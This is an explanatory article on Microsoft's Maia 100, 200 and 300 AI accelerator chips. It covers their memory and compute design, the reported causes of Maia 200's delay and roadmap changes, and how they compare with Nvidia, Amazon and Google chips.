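# Microsoft's Maia AI chips: Maia 100, its delayed successor, Maia 200 and Maia 300

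## What is Maia, and what was the first chip built to do?

Maia is a family of chips that Microsoft designs to run artificial intelligence (AI) models in the data centres of Azure, its cloud-computing business. Microsoft does not sell the chips. It showed the first, Maia 100, in November 2023, put the second, Maia 200, into service in January 2026, and announced Maia 300 that October. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, made the first two.

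Each Maia chip is an AI accelerator, a chip built to do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator does many of these multiplications at once, but it is poor at nearly everything else an ordinary processor does. Nvidia makes the most common accelerators, which are called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they were originally designed for computer graphics.

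### Why memory sets the pace

Training a model means setting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A company pays for training when it makes a model and for inference every time somebody uses one, and SiliconANGLE (2026) described inference as a growing part of the cost of operating AI.

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt. Because all the tokens are available from the start, the chip can fetch each weight from memory once and apply it to every token, so the speed of its arithmetic limits this phase. During decode, the model writes its reply one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the weights again for every new token, along with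 the KV cache, the stored record of earlier tokens. It does so little arithmetic on each number it fetches that the arithmetic units are idle for most of decode, and making them faster without changing the memory would barely speed up the reply. Microsoft was still designing around this difference between the phases in its next chip, according to ServeTheHome's *Microsoft's Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

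Much of the engineering in an accelerator therefore goes into moving data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks memory chips beside the processor and delivers data far faster than ordinary memory. CoWoS is TSMC's method of mounting the processor and its HBM side by side in one package, on a slab of silicon whose fine wiring joins them through thousands of connections. The processor also contains SRAM, which is faster still but takes up so much area that even a very large chip has room for only hundreds of megabytes.

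The other way to reduce the load on memory is to store each number in fewer bits. An eight-bit weight takes half the space and half the time to fetch of a sixteen-bit one, and a four-bit weight takes a quarter. The circuits that multiply the weights can be smaller too. Using fewer bits adds rounding error, which a model can tolerate up to a point.

### Why a cloud company designs its own

In early 2023 Nvidia could not meet demand. Microsoft was rationing GPUs among some of its own teams, according to a report by the technology news site The Information, cited in Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft is developing an Athena AI chip for large language models*. Nvidia also charged a high mark-up. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a Microsoft chip, "if competitive", could cost a third less than Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Building Its Own AI Chip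 on TSMC's 5nm Process*.

Microsoft buys enough AI chips that saving a third on each could cover Maia's design cost. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft could be secretly working on own AI chip* put the project's reported cost at about $100 million a year. heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* assumed a price of $30,000 for an Nvidia Hopper-generation GPU. A third of that is $10,000, so the savings on 10,000 chips a year would pay for the design work. The consultancy Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper GPUs in 2024 alone, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft bought twice as many Nvidia Hopper GPUs as other big tech* (2024). These savings depend on Patel's condition that the chip be "competitive", because a chip at two-thirds of the price that does half the work costs more than Nvidia's for the same amount of work.

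Microsoft also knows which models it runs, so it can leave out of its chips what those models do not need, while Nvidia has to sell to everybody. The analyst Jack Gold made this argument in TechTarget's *Microsoft launches custom AI, server chips for Azure*, though he did not think the first Maia matched Nvidia's best chip for the most demanding work.

The drawbacks of building a new chip are the wait and the software it needs. Most AI programs rely at some level on Nvidia's software, so a new chip is of little use until someone writes a replacement. *Inside Maia 100* (Xu and Ramakrishnan, 2024), a Microsoft talk at the chip-design conference Hot Chips, listed what Microsoft had to supply: compilers, libraries of ready-made routines, a debugger, a profiler, and a simulator for programmers who don't have the chip. Microsoft wanted a model written in PyTorch, the usual framework, to run on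 Maia after a change of a line or two. Programmers who want the most speed have to write more code. An attention routine (the step in which a model consults earlier tokens) takes hundreds of lines in Triton, an open-source language from OpenAI that works across different chips, and thousands in Maia's own low-level language.

The years it takes to design a chip may be a worse problem, because its architects must guess what AI models will look like when it arrives.

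### From Athena to Ignite

Before Maia, Microsoft's Project Catapult had used reprogrammable chips for search and AI (Patel and Xie, 2023, *Microsoft Infrastructure*). Rani Borkar, who runs Azure's hardware group, told The Verge that the effort that led to the new chips began in 2017, when Microsoft started rethinking its cloud hardware as a whole (interview preserved in AIPressRoom's *Microsoft is finally making custom chips*).

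Microsoft reportedly began developing the AI chip in 2019. The Information broke the story on 18 April 2023, citing two anonymous people with direct knowledge of the project, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Pinning its AI Hopes on In-House 'Athena' Chip*. The chip was code-named Athena, and a small group of Microsoft and OpenAI employees already had it for testing.

Microsoft announced the chip as Maia 100 at its Ignite conference on 15 November 2023, together with Cobalt 100, a general-purpose processor. Patel and Xie identified Maia 100 as Athena and noted that Microsoft was the last of the four big American cloud and internet companies to unveil an AI accelerator, after Amazon, Google and Meta. Google had been renting its accelerators to customers since 2018, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft unveils first in-house AI and cloud chips*.

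Accounts of the chip's purpose differ. The April 2023 reports described Athena as a chip for training large language models. At Ignite, Microsoft said it was for both training and inference, and named OpenAI's models, Bing, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT as intended workloads. At Hot Chips nine months later, the speakers presented it as a chip for running OpenAI's models in production and justified much of the design by the demands of inference. In June 2025, The Decoder's *Microsoft's Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia's Blackwell* summarised another report by The Information, which said Microsoft had originally designed Maia 100 for image processing.

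These accounts need not conflict. A team that started in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, could well have planned for images at first and changed its plans as language models became more important. The floor plan that Xu and Ramakrishnan showed includes an image decoder, but this is weak evidence because Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have image decoders too.

### Inside Maia 100

At launch, Microsoft disclosed little about Maia 100 except that it has 105 billion transistors and is made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Xu and Ramakrishnan gave more details in 2024. The processor measures about 820 square millimetres, close to the largest size a chip factory can print in one exposure, and shares a CoWoS package with 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

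The natural comparison is Nvidia's H100, a GPU in heavy demand in November 2023. In the table below, the H100's memory size comes from TechSpot, its date and transistor count from Data Center Dynamics, and its other figures from Nvidia's specification for the SXM version, which is used in large AI servers. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.

| | Maia 100 | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
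| Announced | November 2023 | March 2022 |
| Transistors | 105 billion | 80 billion |
| Memory | 64 GB, HBM2E | 80 GB, HBM3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 0.8 petaflops | 0.99 petaflops |
| Peak speed, fewer bits | 1.5 (9-bit), 3 (6-bit) | 2.0 (8-bit) |
| Power | 500 W in use, 700 W by design | up to 700 W |

Maia 100 came out twenty months after the H100 and has more transistors. Its arithmetic speed is comparable, but its HBM2E memory is a generation older than the H100's HBM3 and has little more than half the bandwidth.

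A rough calculation shows how this slows decode. A model with 50 billion weights at nine bits each fills about 56 gigabytes, so it just fits in Maia 100's memory. To write one token for one user, the chip must read all the weights, which takes 31 milliseconds at 1.8 terabytes a second and limits the reply to about 32 tokens a second. An H100 would need about 17 milliseconds to read them. The arithmetic for that token, at two operations per weight, would take Maia less than a tenth of a millisecond. Serving many users together helps a great deal, because the chip can then read the weights once for all of them. But each user also needs a KV cache, and only 8 gigabytes remain for those.

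ServeTheHome's *Microsoft MAIA 100 AI Accelerator for Azure* (2024) pointed out that using older memory kept Microsoft from competing with Nvidia and AMD for scarce supplies of the newest HBM. It also guessed that Microsoft must be able to make the chip for much less than an Nvidia GPU costs. That is plausible, but Microsoft has not published a cost for Maia 100.

Maia 100 could reduce the load on memory by storing numbers in fewer bits. It was the first chip to implement the MX, or "microscaling", number formats, which Microsoft developed into an industry standard with Nvidia, AMD and others. An MX format stores numbers in small blocks that share a scaling factor, so each number needs only a few bits of its own. At six bits each, the weights in the example shrink to 37.5 gigabytes, and reading them takes 21 milliseconds.

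Maia 100 also has a very large amount of SRAM, about 500 megabytes. The weights of a large model are far too big to fit in it, but it can hold the intermediate results of a calculation, which leaves the HBM free to deliver weights. Software decides what goes into this SRAM, rather than hardware as in an ordinary cache. The chip has 64 small processing units called tiles, in 16 clusters of four. Each tile has one engine for multiplying matrices, another for the remaining arithmetic and others that only move data. Hardware flags hold back each command until its inputs have arrived. The chip can therefore load the next batch of numbers while the multipliers work on the current one.

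Models too big for one chip have to run on several, so the network connecting the chips matters. Each Maia 100 has twelve Ethernet links of 400 gigabits a second, which gives the 4.8 terabits a second that Microsoft advertised. Lockwood reports in *Maia 100* that nine links run to the three other chips in the same server and three run to switches outside it. That division probably explains a less prominent figure in Microsoft's slides, 1.2 terabits a second for traffic between any two chips, which is the total for three links. The full 4.8 terabits a second is available for certain regular patterns of exchange, and Microsoft arranged its matrix multiplications to use those patterns. Each chip keeps its share of the weights in its own memory and collects the intermediate results it needs, which are much smaller than the weights, from its neighbours.

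Azure's large Nvidia clusters link their servers with InfiniBand, a specialised networking technology. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, argued for Ethernet in his slides, saying that many vendors make the equipment and competition keeps it cheap.

The chips run too hot to be cooled by air, and Microsoft had not built its data centres for large liquid chillers, so it put a cabinet called the "sidekick" next to each rack. As Microsoft described it at launch, cold liquid flows from the sidekick to metal plates on top of the chips, absorbs heat as it passes through channels in the plates, and returns to the sidekick, which works like a car radiator. The racks were also new, and wider than Microsoft's usual ones to make room for the power and network cables.

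### OpenAI's part

Both companies described OpenAI's role in general terms, and neither named a feature that changed because of it. Microsoft said OpenAI had "provided feedback". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI was excited when Microsoft first shared its designs, and that the two companies had since worked together to refine the chip and test it with OpenAI's models. By Altman's account, Microsoft already had a design when OpenAI became involved. Maginative's *Microsoft Unveils Azure Maia 100 and Cobalt 100 Chips* (2023) went further, describing close collaboration during the design process.

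At launch, Microsoft was testing the chip with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, but released no results.

### What Maia 100 did in production

In November 2023, Microsoft planned to start installing the chips early in 2024, at first for services such as its AI assistant Copilot and the Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said partners and customers would get access after that. When asked how many chips there would be, a spokesperson said only that "initial servers" were online, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Reveals Custom 128-Core Arm Datacenter CPU, Massive Maia 100 GPU*.

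Microsoft gave the same level of detail in later statements. On its earnings call for the quarter to June 2024, it said it had added Maia to its accelerators. A quarter later, Nadella listed Maia 100 among the accelerators that Microsoft offers. However, Russinovich's *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation*, a slide deck from after May 2024, marked Maia 100 as "Internal" and Nvidia's H100 and AMD's MI300X as available to customers.

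Microsoft named services that Maia 100 would run and models it was testing on the chip, but no customers. By contrast, when it launched the Cobalt 100 processor alongside Maia 100, it said Cobalt was already running Teams and Azure SQL, and within a year it was naming outside customers such as Databricks, Siemens and Snowflake.

Press reports suggest that Microsoft used Maia 100 less than it had announced. In June 2025, about eighteen months after the planned start, The Decoder wrote that the chip was still only in internal testing and ran neither ChatGPT nor Copilot. TechSpot wrote that it had seen limited use beyond internal testing because Microsoft designed it before the surge in generative AI. Both were summarising the same article in The Information, which relied on unnamed sources, so they are not independent evidence. Nothing in Microsoft's own statements contradicts that article.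 Most likely, Microsoft installed some Maia 100 servers, used them to learn how to build and program such a system, and did not move a major service onto them.

Microsoft planned to follow Maia 100 in 2025 with a chip code-named Braga, but that chip slipped to 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025). Maia 100 was therefore Microsoft's only in-house AI accelerator for more than two years.

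## Why did the second chip come late?

*Microsoft's AI Chip Effort Falls Behind*, by Wayne Ma and Qianer Liu of The Information, reported on 27 June 2025 that Microsoft was taking much longer than expected to design Braga, the successor to Maia 100. Reuters carried the main points the same day, including a delay of at least six months in mass production.

The article, which cited three people involved in the effort, blamed the delay on unanticipated design changes, staffing constraints and high turnover, according to Reuters. It also forecast that Braga would fall well short of Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia GPUs released in late 2024. Microsoft did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

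Braga is almost certainly the chip that Microsoft launched in January 2026 as Maia 200. Microsoft's launch post, *Maia 200*, gives no code name, but xpu.pub's *Microsoft Maia 200 Beats Blackwell’s Efficiency* (2026) and Prickett Morgan's *Microsoft Takes On Other Clouds With “Braga” Maia 200 AI Compute Engines* (2026) use both names for the same chip. Chougule's *Microsoft’s Next-Gen AI Chip Faces Production Delay Until 2026* did so months before the launch. The dates also match, since Investing.com's *Microsoft adjusts AI chip roadmap, scales back designs through 2028* (2025) has Maia 200 moving from 2025 to 2026, as Braga did.

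*Microsoft Recalibrates Its AI Chip Roadmap*, from the investor site GuruFocus, instead describes Braga as a follow-up to Maia 200. That would require another chip between Maia 100 and Braga, but the roadmap that The Decoder took from The Information doesn't include one. GuruFocus probably mistook one chip with two names for two chips.

### How a late change costs months

Architects decide what a chip should contain, and engineers describe its circuits in a specialised programming language. They test that description by simulating it, which is very slow. A software simulator might run a thousand clock cycles of a large chip per second, while the finished chip runs a billion or more, so simulating one second of the chip's operation would take about twelve days. Engineers therefore run huge numbers of short tests on many computers, and they have to repeat a large share of them after each change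 to the design.

At the design freeze, managers stop accepting new features so that engineers can finish the layout, which fixes the position of every transistor and wire. Even a small change to the layout can affect many other parts of the chip. Moving one block lengthens the wires to its neighbours, which can delay signals enough to make the circuit produce wrong results.

The next step is tape-out, when the company sends the final design to the factory. The factory makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing the circuits layer by layer. For an advanced process, the masks cost millions of dollars, and the first chips take months to come back. Engineers test these chips for faults that did not show up in simulations. If a fault is serious, the company may have to correct the design, pay for new masks and wait months for another batch. Mass production starts once the test chips work well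 enough.

Suppose a customer asks, a few weeks before the design freeze, for one more number format in the engine that multiplies matrices. Adding it makes the engine slightly bigger, and a chip laid out like Maia 100 has an engine in each of its 64 tiles. If the chip already fills almost the whole area that the factory can print, something else has to shrink. Engineers must then retest the engine, the tile around it and the cluster around that, and programmers have to add the format to the compiler. The same request would have added only a few lines to a specification if it had come a year earlier, but would require new masks if it came after tape-out.

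Microsoft's design process probably made late changes even more disruptive. According to its launch post, the company used a detailed model of the chip and its workloads from the earliest stages to design the processor, network and system software together. This helps engineers catch mistakes early, but it also means that a change to the processor can force changes to the network and software.

### Did OpenAI ask for the changes?

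The Reuters story does not mention OpenAI, but two other summaries of the same article do. The Decoder wrote that Microsoft added features at OpenAI's request and that these made the chip unstable in simulations. TechSpot added that the request came late in development. In January 2026, HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Accelerators To Boost Cloud AI Independence* used stronger language, describing changes "reportedly demanded by OpenAI". It credited The Information by way of Reuters, but the Reuters story had not made that claim.

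These accounts all rely on one article and its unnamed sources, so together they are no stronger evidence than the article alone. None of them identifies the features or makes clear how many of the three people described the request.

The claim is still plausible. OpenAI employees were testing the first Maia chip by April 2023, and Microsoft intended the second to run OpenAI's models too, so OpenAI most likely did ask for changes. Microsoft most likely agreed to them at a stage when they would delay the chip, though it controlled the schedule and could have refused.

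Refusing also had a drawback. Ma and Liu argued that the pace of AI development makes it harder for specialised chips to keep up with Nvidia's more general ones. Microsoft may have had to choose between releasing a chip on time that suited its most important user badly and delaying it to improve the fit.

Delays make a custom chip less competitive because Nvidia keeps releasing new GPUs, and each month brings the chip closer to competing with Nvidia's next generation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has asked why anyone would build a custom chip that is no better than one they could buy, according to TechSpot.

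The unchanged deadline and the resignations that followed Microsoft's acceptance of the changes may have done as much damage as the changes themselves. The Decoder reported that managers kept to the original design-freeze deadline even though the simulations were unstable, and described mounting pressure and a wave of resignations. TechSpot wrote that some teams lost up to 20 per cent of their members.

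If these accounts are right, the causes Reuters listed separately were closely connected. The new features added work, and the fixed deadline left no extra time for it. Some of the engineers who knew the design best then left, and their replacements would have needed months to understand a chip of this size well enough to find its faults. A later freeze would have meant admitting to a delay that happened anyway, but it might have helped Microsoft keep more of the team.

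GuruFocus wrote that Microsoft finished Braga's design in June 2025, six months late. If so, the whole delay came before tape-out, which fits the reports of trouble in simulation. But GuruFocus is weak evidence because it confused the names, and the other summaries do not cover this point.

### The roadmap and its revision

Microsoft planned to follow Maia 100 with Braga in 2025, Braga-R in 2026 and Clea in 2027, according to The Decoder's summary. All three were for inference, because Microsoft had dropped a planned training chip in early 2024. Releasing a new chip every year leaves little room for error, since engineers who are still fixing one design cannot start on the next.

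On 2 July 2025 Investing.com, again summarising The Information, reported that Microsoft executives had told the chip team about a revised plan at a meeting the previous week, when news of the delay came out. Microsoft would concentrate on less ambitious designs through 2028 and allow more time for some of the chips already in development. It aimed to simplify the work and still have chips that could compete with Nvidia's.

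| Chip | Earlier plan | Reported plan after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Braga | 2025 | 2026 |
| Interim chip, probably "Maia 280" | none | 2027 |
| Braga-R | 2026 | 2028 |
| Clea | 2027 | after 2028 |

The new dates for Braga-R and Clea come from GuruFocus and are the least certain in the table, though they are consistent with Investing.com's report of longer timelines.

The interim chip, the main addition, would link two Braga chips together. Zafar's *Microsoft’s In-House AI Chip Delayed As Firm Worried About Losing To NVIDIA* attributes this to two of The Information's sources. Linking two existing processors is much less risky than designing a new one, because the engineers already know that the processor works. Most of the new work is in the connection between the two halves and the package that holds them. Nvidia had also built Blackwell from two linked pieces of silicon.

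Zafar also reported that Microsoft's executives thought the new chips could outperform Nvidia's 2027 products by as much as 30 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the forecast that a single Braga would fall well short of Blackwell, which Nvidia had been selling since 2024. The executives may have meant performance per watt, which Zafar named as Microsoft's target. Linking two chips roughly doubles both their speed and their power use, so the pair would be about as efficient as one Braga, and Braga itself would have to be very efficient for the executives to be right. But the June article had said that Microsoft was unlikely to compete with Nvidia on performance per watt before Clea, so either the executives were too optimistic or The Information's sources in June were too pessimistic.

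The revision also affected Marvell, an American chip company that Microsoft had hired for some of the design work, according to investingLive (2025). In *Microsoft Reportedly Eyes 2027 Interim AI Chip Amid In-House Design Delays* (2025), the market research firm TrendForce described Microsoft's progress on custom chips as relatively slow and expected production of the next Maia chips to start growing in 2026.

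### How the forecasts turned out

The forecast for Braga's date was right. Microsoft launched it as Maia 200 on 26 January 2026 and said it was already deployed near Des Moines, Iowa, but Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) described the chips that day as still on their way to data centres in Iowa. If the original target was the middle of 2025, as HotHardware reports, the chip was about seven months late, close to the minimum delay The Information had reported.

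The forecast for Maia 200's performance looks less reliable, because xpu.pub judged the chip's raw performance to be similar to Blackwell's at much lower power. However, Microsoft had withheld many details.

Microsoft did not mention a delay in its launch post. It said that AI models were running on the chip within days of the first packaged parts arriving, and that the time from first silicon to the first rack in a data centre was less than half that of "comparable AI infrastructure programs", which it did not name. Microsoft credited this speed to early work on the network and the liquid cooling, which it had tested before the chip existed.

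This claim is compatible with the reported delay, because Microsoft started counting when the first silicon arrived, and the reported trouble came earlier, in design and simulation. If GuruFocus is right that the design was ready only in June 2025, Microsoft and TSMC had about seven months to make, package, test and install the chip. That would be very fast for a processor of this size, and would mean the test silicon had no serious faults. The months of extra simulation may have helped.

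The July 2025 account of what would follow has held up less well. Microsoft's chip for 2027 is Maia 300, not the interim pair of linked Bragas that Zafar described. *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Maia 300 has four computing chiplets (small separate pieces of silicon that work as one processor) on TSMC's 2-nanometre process. This is a bigger step than the interim chip, since Maia 200 uses a 3-nanometre process and moving a design to a new process means redoing its layout and much of its testing. Microsoft may have dropped the interim chip or made it more ambitious after Maia 200 went well.

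Microsoft's plans for how many chips to make have changed less. In 2025 its executives wanted to eventually make hundreds of thousands a year, according to Zafar. GDN Online says The Information reported in August 2026 that Microsoft was negotiating with TSMC for capacity to make more than 300,000 Maia 300 chips for delivery in 2027.

Maia 300 could still be late. McCallion's *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative* (2026) said it would go into production in 2027, and Times of Oman's *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027* (2026) gave the same year for the first production deployments. Neither gave a month or quarter.

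It is also unclear which chip on the old roadmap, if any, became Maia 300. The Decoder equated Maia 300 with Clea in June 2025, when Clea was still due in 2027. News of the revision came later, and according to GuruFocus, the revision moved Clea beyond 2028. Microsoft may have brought Clea forward again, or given the name Maia 300 to a different design.

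## How do Maia 200 and Maia 300 work, and how far do their figures hold?

Maia 200 is Microsoft's first chip designed only for inference. Saurabh Dighe, a Microsoft vice-president who works on its architecture, said in Semi Doped's *An Interview with Microsoft's Saurabh Dighe About Maia 200* that the chip would look very different and use more power if the company had wanted the highest peak speed or a chip for training as well. It is a single large processor with over 140 billion transistors, made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and has a design power of 750 watts. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) is the most detailed account of its design.

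### How a request moves through Maia 200

When a prompt arrives, the model's weights are already in HBM. Maia 200 has 216 gigabytes of HBM, which can deliver 7 terabytes a second. The chip works through the model one layer at a time. Circuits called DMA (direct memory access) engines copy each layer's weights from HBM into the SRAM in blocks, loading the next block while the chip computes with the current one, as in Maia 100.

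The 272 megabytes of SRAM have two levels. Like Maia 100, the chip groups its tiles into clusters. The tiles in a cluster share one pool of SRAM, and each tile also has a smaller store of its own. If several clusters need the same numbers, the chip reads them from HBM once and sends a copy to each. HBM could refill the whole SRAM in about 39 microseconds, so most weights only pass through the SRAM. Programmers use it to keep numbers that a layer needs repeatedly, such as partial results.

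The tensor unit in each tile multiplies the weights by the activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next. Signal65's *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon* (2026) lists the chip's peak speeds as 10.1 petaflops in the four-bit format FP4, 5.1 in the eight-bit FP8 and 1.3 in the sixteen-bit BF16. Training relies heavily on sixteen-bit arithmetic, so a chip for both training and inference would need a much higher BF16 speed. The tensor unit can also multiply four-bit weights by eight-bit activations, which saves memory on the weights and keeps more precision in the results. A vector processor in each tile does the remaining arithmetic, including softmax, the part of attention that turns raw scores into proportions.

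A large model needs several chips, and they have to exchange partial results at every layer if they share its matrix multiplications. Maia 200 has a network controller on the processor that can send 1.4 terabytes a second while receiving as much. Microsoft adds the two to get its figure of 2.8 terabytes a second. Each tray holds four chips, with direct links between every pair, so the heaviest traffic doesn't have to pass through a switch. Ethernet switches connect the trays within a rack, and they can join up to 128 racks into a cluster of 6,144 chips.

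Many AI clusters have a fast scale-up network for chips that work closely together and a separate, slower network between groups of chips. Maia 200 uses one Ethernet network for both. Microsoft's own protocol runs on top of it and spreads each message over many paths to avoid congestion. After the model's last layer, the chips select a token, add its entries to the KV cache and start again at the first layer.

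NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* warned that the SRAM could become a bottleneck. Maia 100 had about 500 megabytes of SRAM, and total SRAM bandwidth is about 60 per cent lower in Maia 200. Microsoft focused on HBM instead, which has 3.4 times the capacity and 3.9 times the bandwidth of Maia 100's. That is probably the better choice for decode, which depends mostly on HBM.

The chip is also easier to install than Maia 100, which needed its own wide racks. Maia 200 uses the same standard rack design as Azure's GPUs and works in data centres with air or liquid cooling. Its processor measures 820 square millimetres, and a piece of silicon that large is quite likely to have a manufacturing flaw. Microsoft included spare tiles and SRAM so that it can still use many flawed chips.

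Software has to plan nearly all of this data movement in advance. Microsoft's development kit, released as a preview, offers much the same tools as Maia 100's, plus a cost calculator. Techzine's *Microsoft's Azure Maia chief on the complex future of AI compute* noted that no competitor's software yet rivals Nvidia's CUDA. That gap probably hurts Microsoft less than it would hurt a company that sells chips, since Microsoft's engineers can tune the models it runs most.

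### How many tokens can it write?

Suppose a chip has to read 100 gigabytes of weights for each decode step, which adds one token to every reply in progress. Maia 200 reads 7 terabytes a second, so each step takes at least 14 milliseconds or so, which limits the chip to about 70 steps a second. Maia 300, at 18 terabytes a second, could do about 180. A single user can't get more tokens per second than these limits, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

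In FP4, 100 gigabytes holds 200 billion weights. At two operations per weight, each token needs 400 billion operations. Maia 200 can do them in 0.04 milliseconds at its peak speed. About 360 requests would therefore have to share a step before the arithmetic took as long as reading the weights.

This calculation ignores the KV cache, which changes the result a great deal. The weights leave 116 gigabytes free on Maia 200, so if each request needs a one-gigabyte cache, only 116 requests fit. Each step then reads the weights and all the caches, 216 gigabytes in total, which takes 31 milliseconds. The chip generates about 3,800 tokens a second in total, or 32 for each user, and memory is still the limit. Shorter conversations have smaller caches, so more requests fit.

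The example also assumes that every token uses every weight. Many models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token. A large group of requests together still uses nearly all the weights, so the chip reads almost as much but calculates less, and the threshold rises above 360. The example also leaves out the arithmetic for attention and delays in the network.

Real programs also fall short of peak speeds. Microsoft presented its own measurements of Maia 200 at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, ServeTheHome reported. Matrix multiplication came very close to the theoretical limit, but attention reached 1.65 petaflops, a third of the FP8 peak. Attention needs both the tensor unit and the vector processor. Microsoft tries to keep both working at the same time, but the vector processor may still be slowing attention down.

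The network results were similarly mixed. Chips reached almost 1.3 terabytes a second when adding up results across a group, and 655 gigabytes a second when every chip sent different data to every other. Mixture-of-experts models depend on the second pattern because each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts.

### What Maia 300 changes

*Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (Peddie, 2026) describes Maia 300 as still a plan with specifications attached. Its four compute chiplets use N2P, a version of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, and other chiplets contain the memory controllers and external connections. Dividing the chip this way lets Microsoft use more silicon than a factory can print in one piece and keep the most advanced process for the arithmetic.

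The disadvantage is that some memory is now further away. According to Deutscher, a compute chiplet can reach a nearby HBM stack faster than a stack on the other side of the package, so software has to put data close to the chiplet that will use it.

The chip power in the table comes from Schilling's *Microsoft Maia 300* (2026). The FP4 speed for Maia 300 is calculated from Peddie's figures.

| | Maia 200 | Maia 300 |
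|---|---|---|
| First deployment | January 2026 | planned for 2027 |
| Memory | 216 GB, HBM3E | 288 GB, HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s |
| Peak speed, FP4 | 10.1 petaflops | about 13.8 petaflops |
| Chip power | 750 W | 1,000 W |
| Chips per rack | 48 | 96 |
| Largest cluster | 6,144 chips | 12,288 chips |

Peddie gives the gain in computing speed as "up to 36%" in a passage that compares whole racks, but the figure is almost certainly per chip. A Maia 300 rack has twice as many chips, so a 36% gain per rack would make each chip about a third slower than Maia 200, despite the newer process and higher power. If the gain is per chip, a Maia 300 rack has about 2.7 times the computing speed and five times the memory bandwidth of a Maia 200 rack. The threshold in the example then falls from 360 requests to about 190, so Maia 300 suits decode better.

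Two smaller changes also help. New instructions in the vector processor speed up softmax, which may improve the weak attention result. The chip can store numbers in fewer than three bits and convert them as it reads them. At that precision, the 200 billion weights in the example would take less than 75 gigabytes, though a model may lose accuracy.

A full rack of 96 accelerators draws up to 167 kilowatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts per accelerator, including the host processors, switches and other equipment. Six switch chips connect the accelerators, and optical links join up to 128 racks into what Microsoft calls a superpod. Chips anywhere in a rack can share a matrix multiplication, while a model's experts or groups of layers can be placed in different racks.

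Microsoft also plans to run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and size each group independently. A service that processes long documents would get more chips for prefill, and a chat service would get more for decode. After processing a prompt, the prefill chips send its KV cache over the network to the decode chips. Even at Maia 200's network speed, sending a one-gigabyte cache would take less than a millisecond. The separation also prevents one very long prompt from interrupting other users' replies.

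### Maia 200 against its rivals

At launch, Microsoft compared Maia 200 with Amazon's Trainium 3 and Google's TPU v7, but not with any Nvidia chip. 3DTested's *Microsoft introduces newest in-house AI chip* extended the comparison to the B300, the faster version of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The table below uses that article's figures where available. The Google column and the other companies' bandwidths come from the makers' specifications.

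| | Maia 200 | Trainium 3 | TPU v7 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, petaflops | 10.1 | 2.5 | not listed | 15 |
| FP8, petaflops | 5.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Memory | 216 GB | 144 GB | 192 GB | 288 GB |
| Bandwidth, TB/s | 7 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 8 |

Microsoft advertised Maia 200 as having three times the FP4 speed of Trainium 3, and on these figures it has four times. But Trainium 3 is no faster in FP4 than in FP8, so Microsoft chose the format in which Maia's lead is largest. In FP8, Maia 200 is twice as fast as Trainium 3 and about 10 per cent faster than Google's TPU, though heise online's *Microsoft Azure* shows the TPU slightly ahead in memory bandwidth. *Maia 200 Aims to Lower AI Inference Costs* (DeMichillie, 2026) called Maia 200 "technically competitive" with Amazon's and Google's chips, which seems fair.

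Maia 200 matches the B300 in FP8 but is well behind in FP4, and it has less memory and slightly less bandwidth. Signal65's *Azure Maia 200* (2026) labels Maia's peak as "dense", meaning that it does not rely on skipping zeros, and Nvidia's 15 petaflops is also a dense figure, so the two are comparable.

Maia 200 compares better with Nvidia's B300 per watt. Microsoft rates Maia 200 at 750 watts and Nvidia specifies up to 1,400 watts for the B300, so Maia has about 1.6 times the memory bandwidth per watt. Chiappetta (2026), in *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster*, reported Microsoft's claim that Maia 200 produces 1.7 times as many tokens per watt as "leading GPUs" on AI features in Teams, Copilot and Cowork. That is plausible if those GPUs were B300s and most of the work was decode. heise online puts Maia's consumption at "under 900 watts", possibly because it counts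 parts that Microsoft's figure leaves out. At 900 watts, Maia would have about 1.4 times the B300's bandwidth per watt.

Microsoft's main claim at launch was 30 per cent better performance per dollar than "the latest generation hardware in our fleet", which it did not name. 3DTested took this to mean Maia 100, but that chip dates from 2023 and was almost certainly not Microsoft's latest hardware in January 2026, so an Nvidia system is more likely.

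The claim could be true even if Maia 200 is slower than an Nvidia GPU. Dylan Patel estimated that a competitive Microsoft chip would cost a third less than the GPU. At that price, Maia 200 would need only about 87 per cent of the GPU's speed to offer 30 per cent more performance per dollar. Much of the advantage may therefore come from avoiding Nvidia's mark-up rather than from Maia's design.

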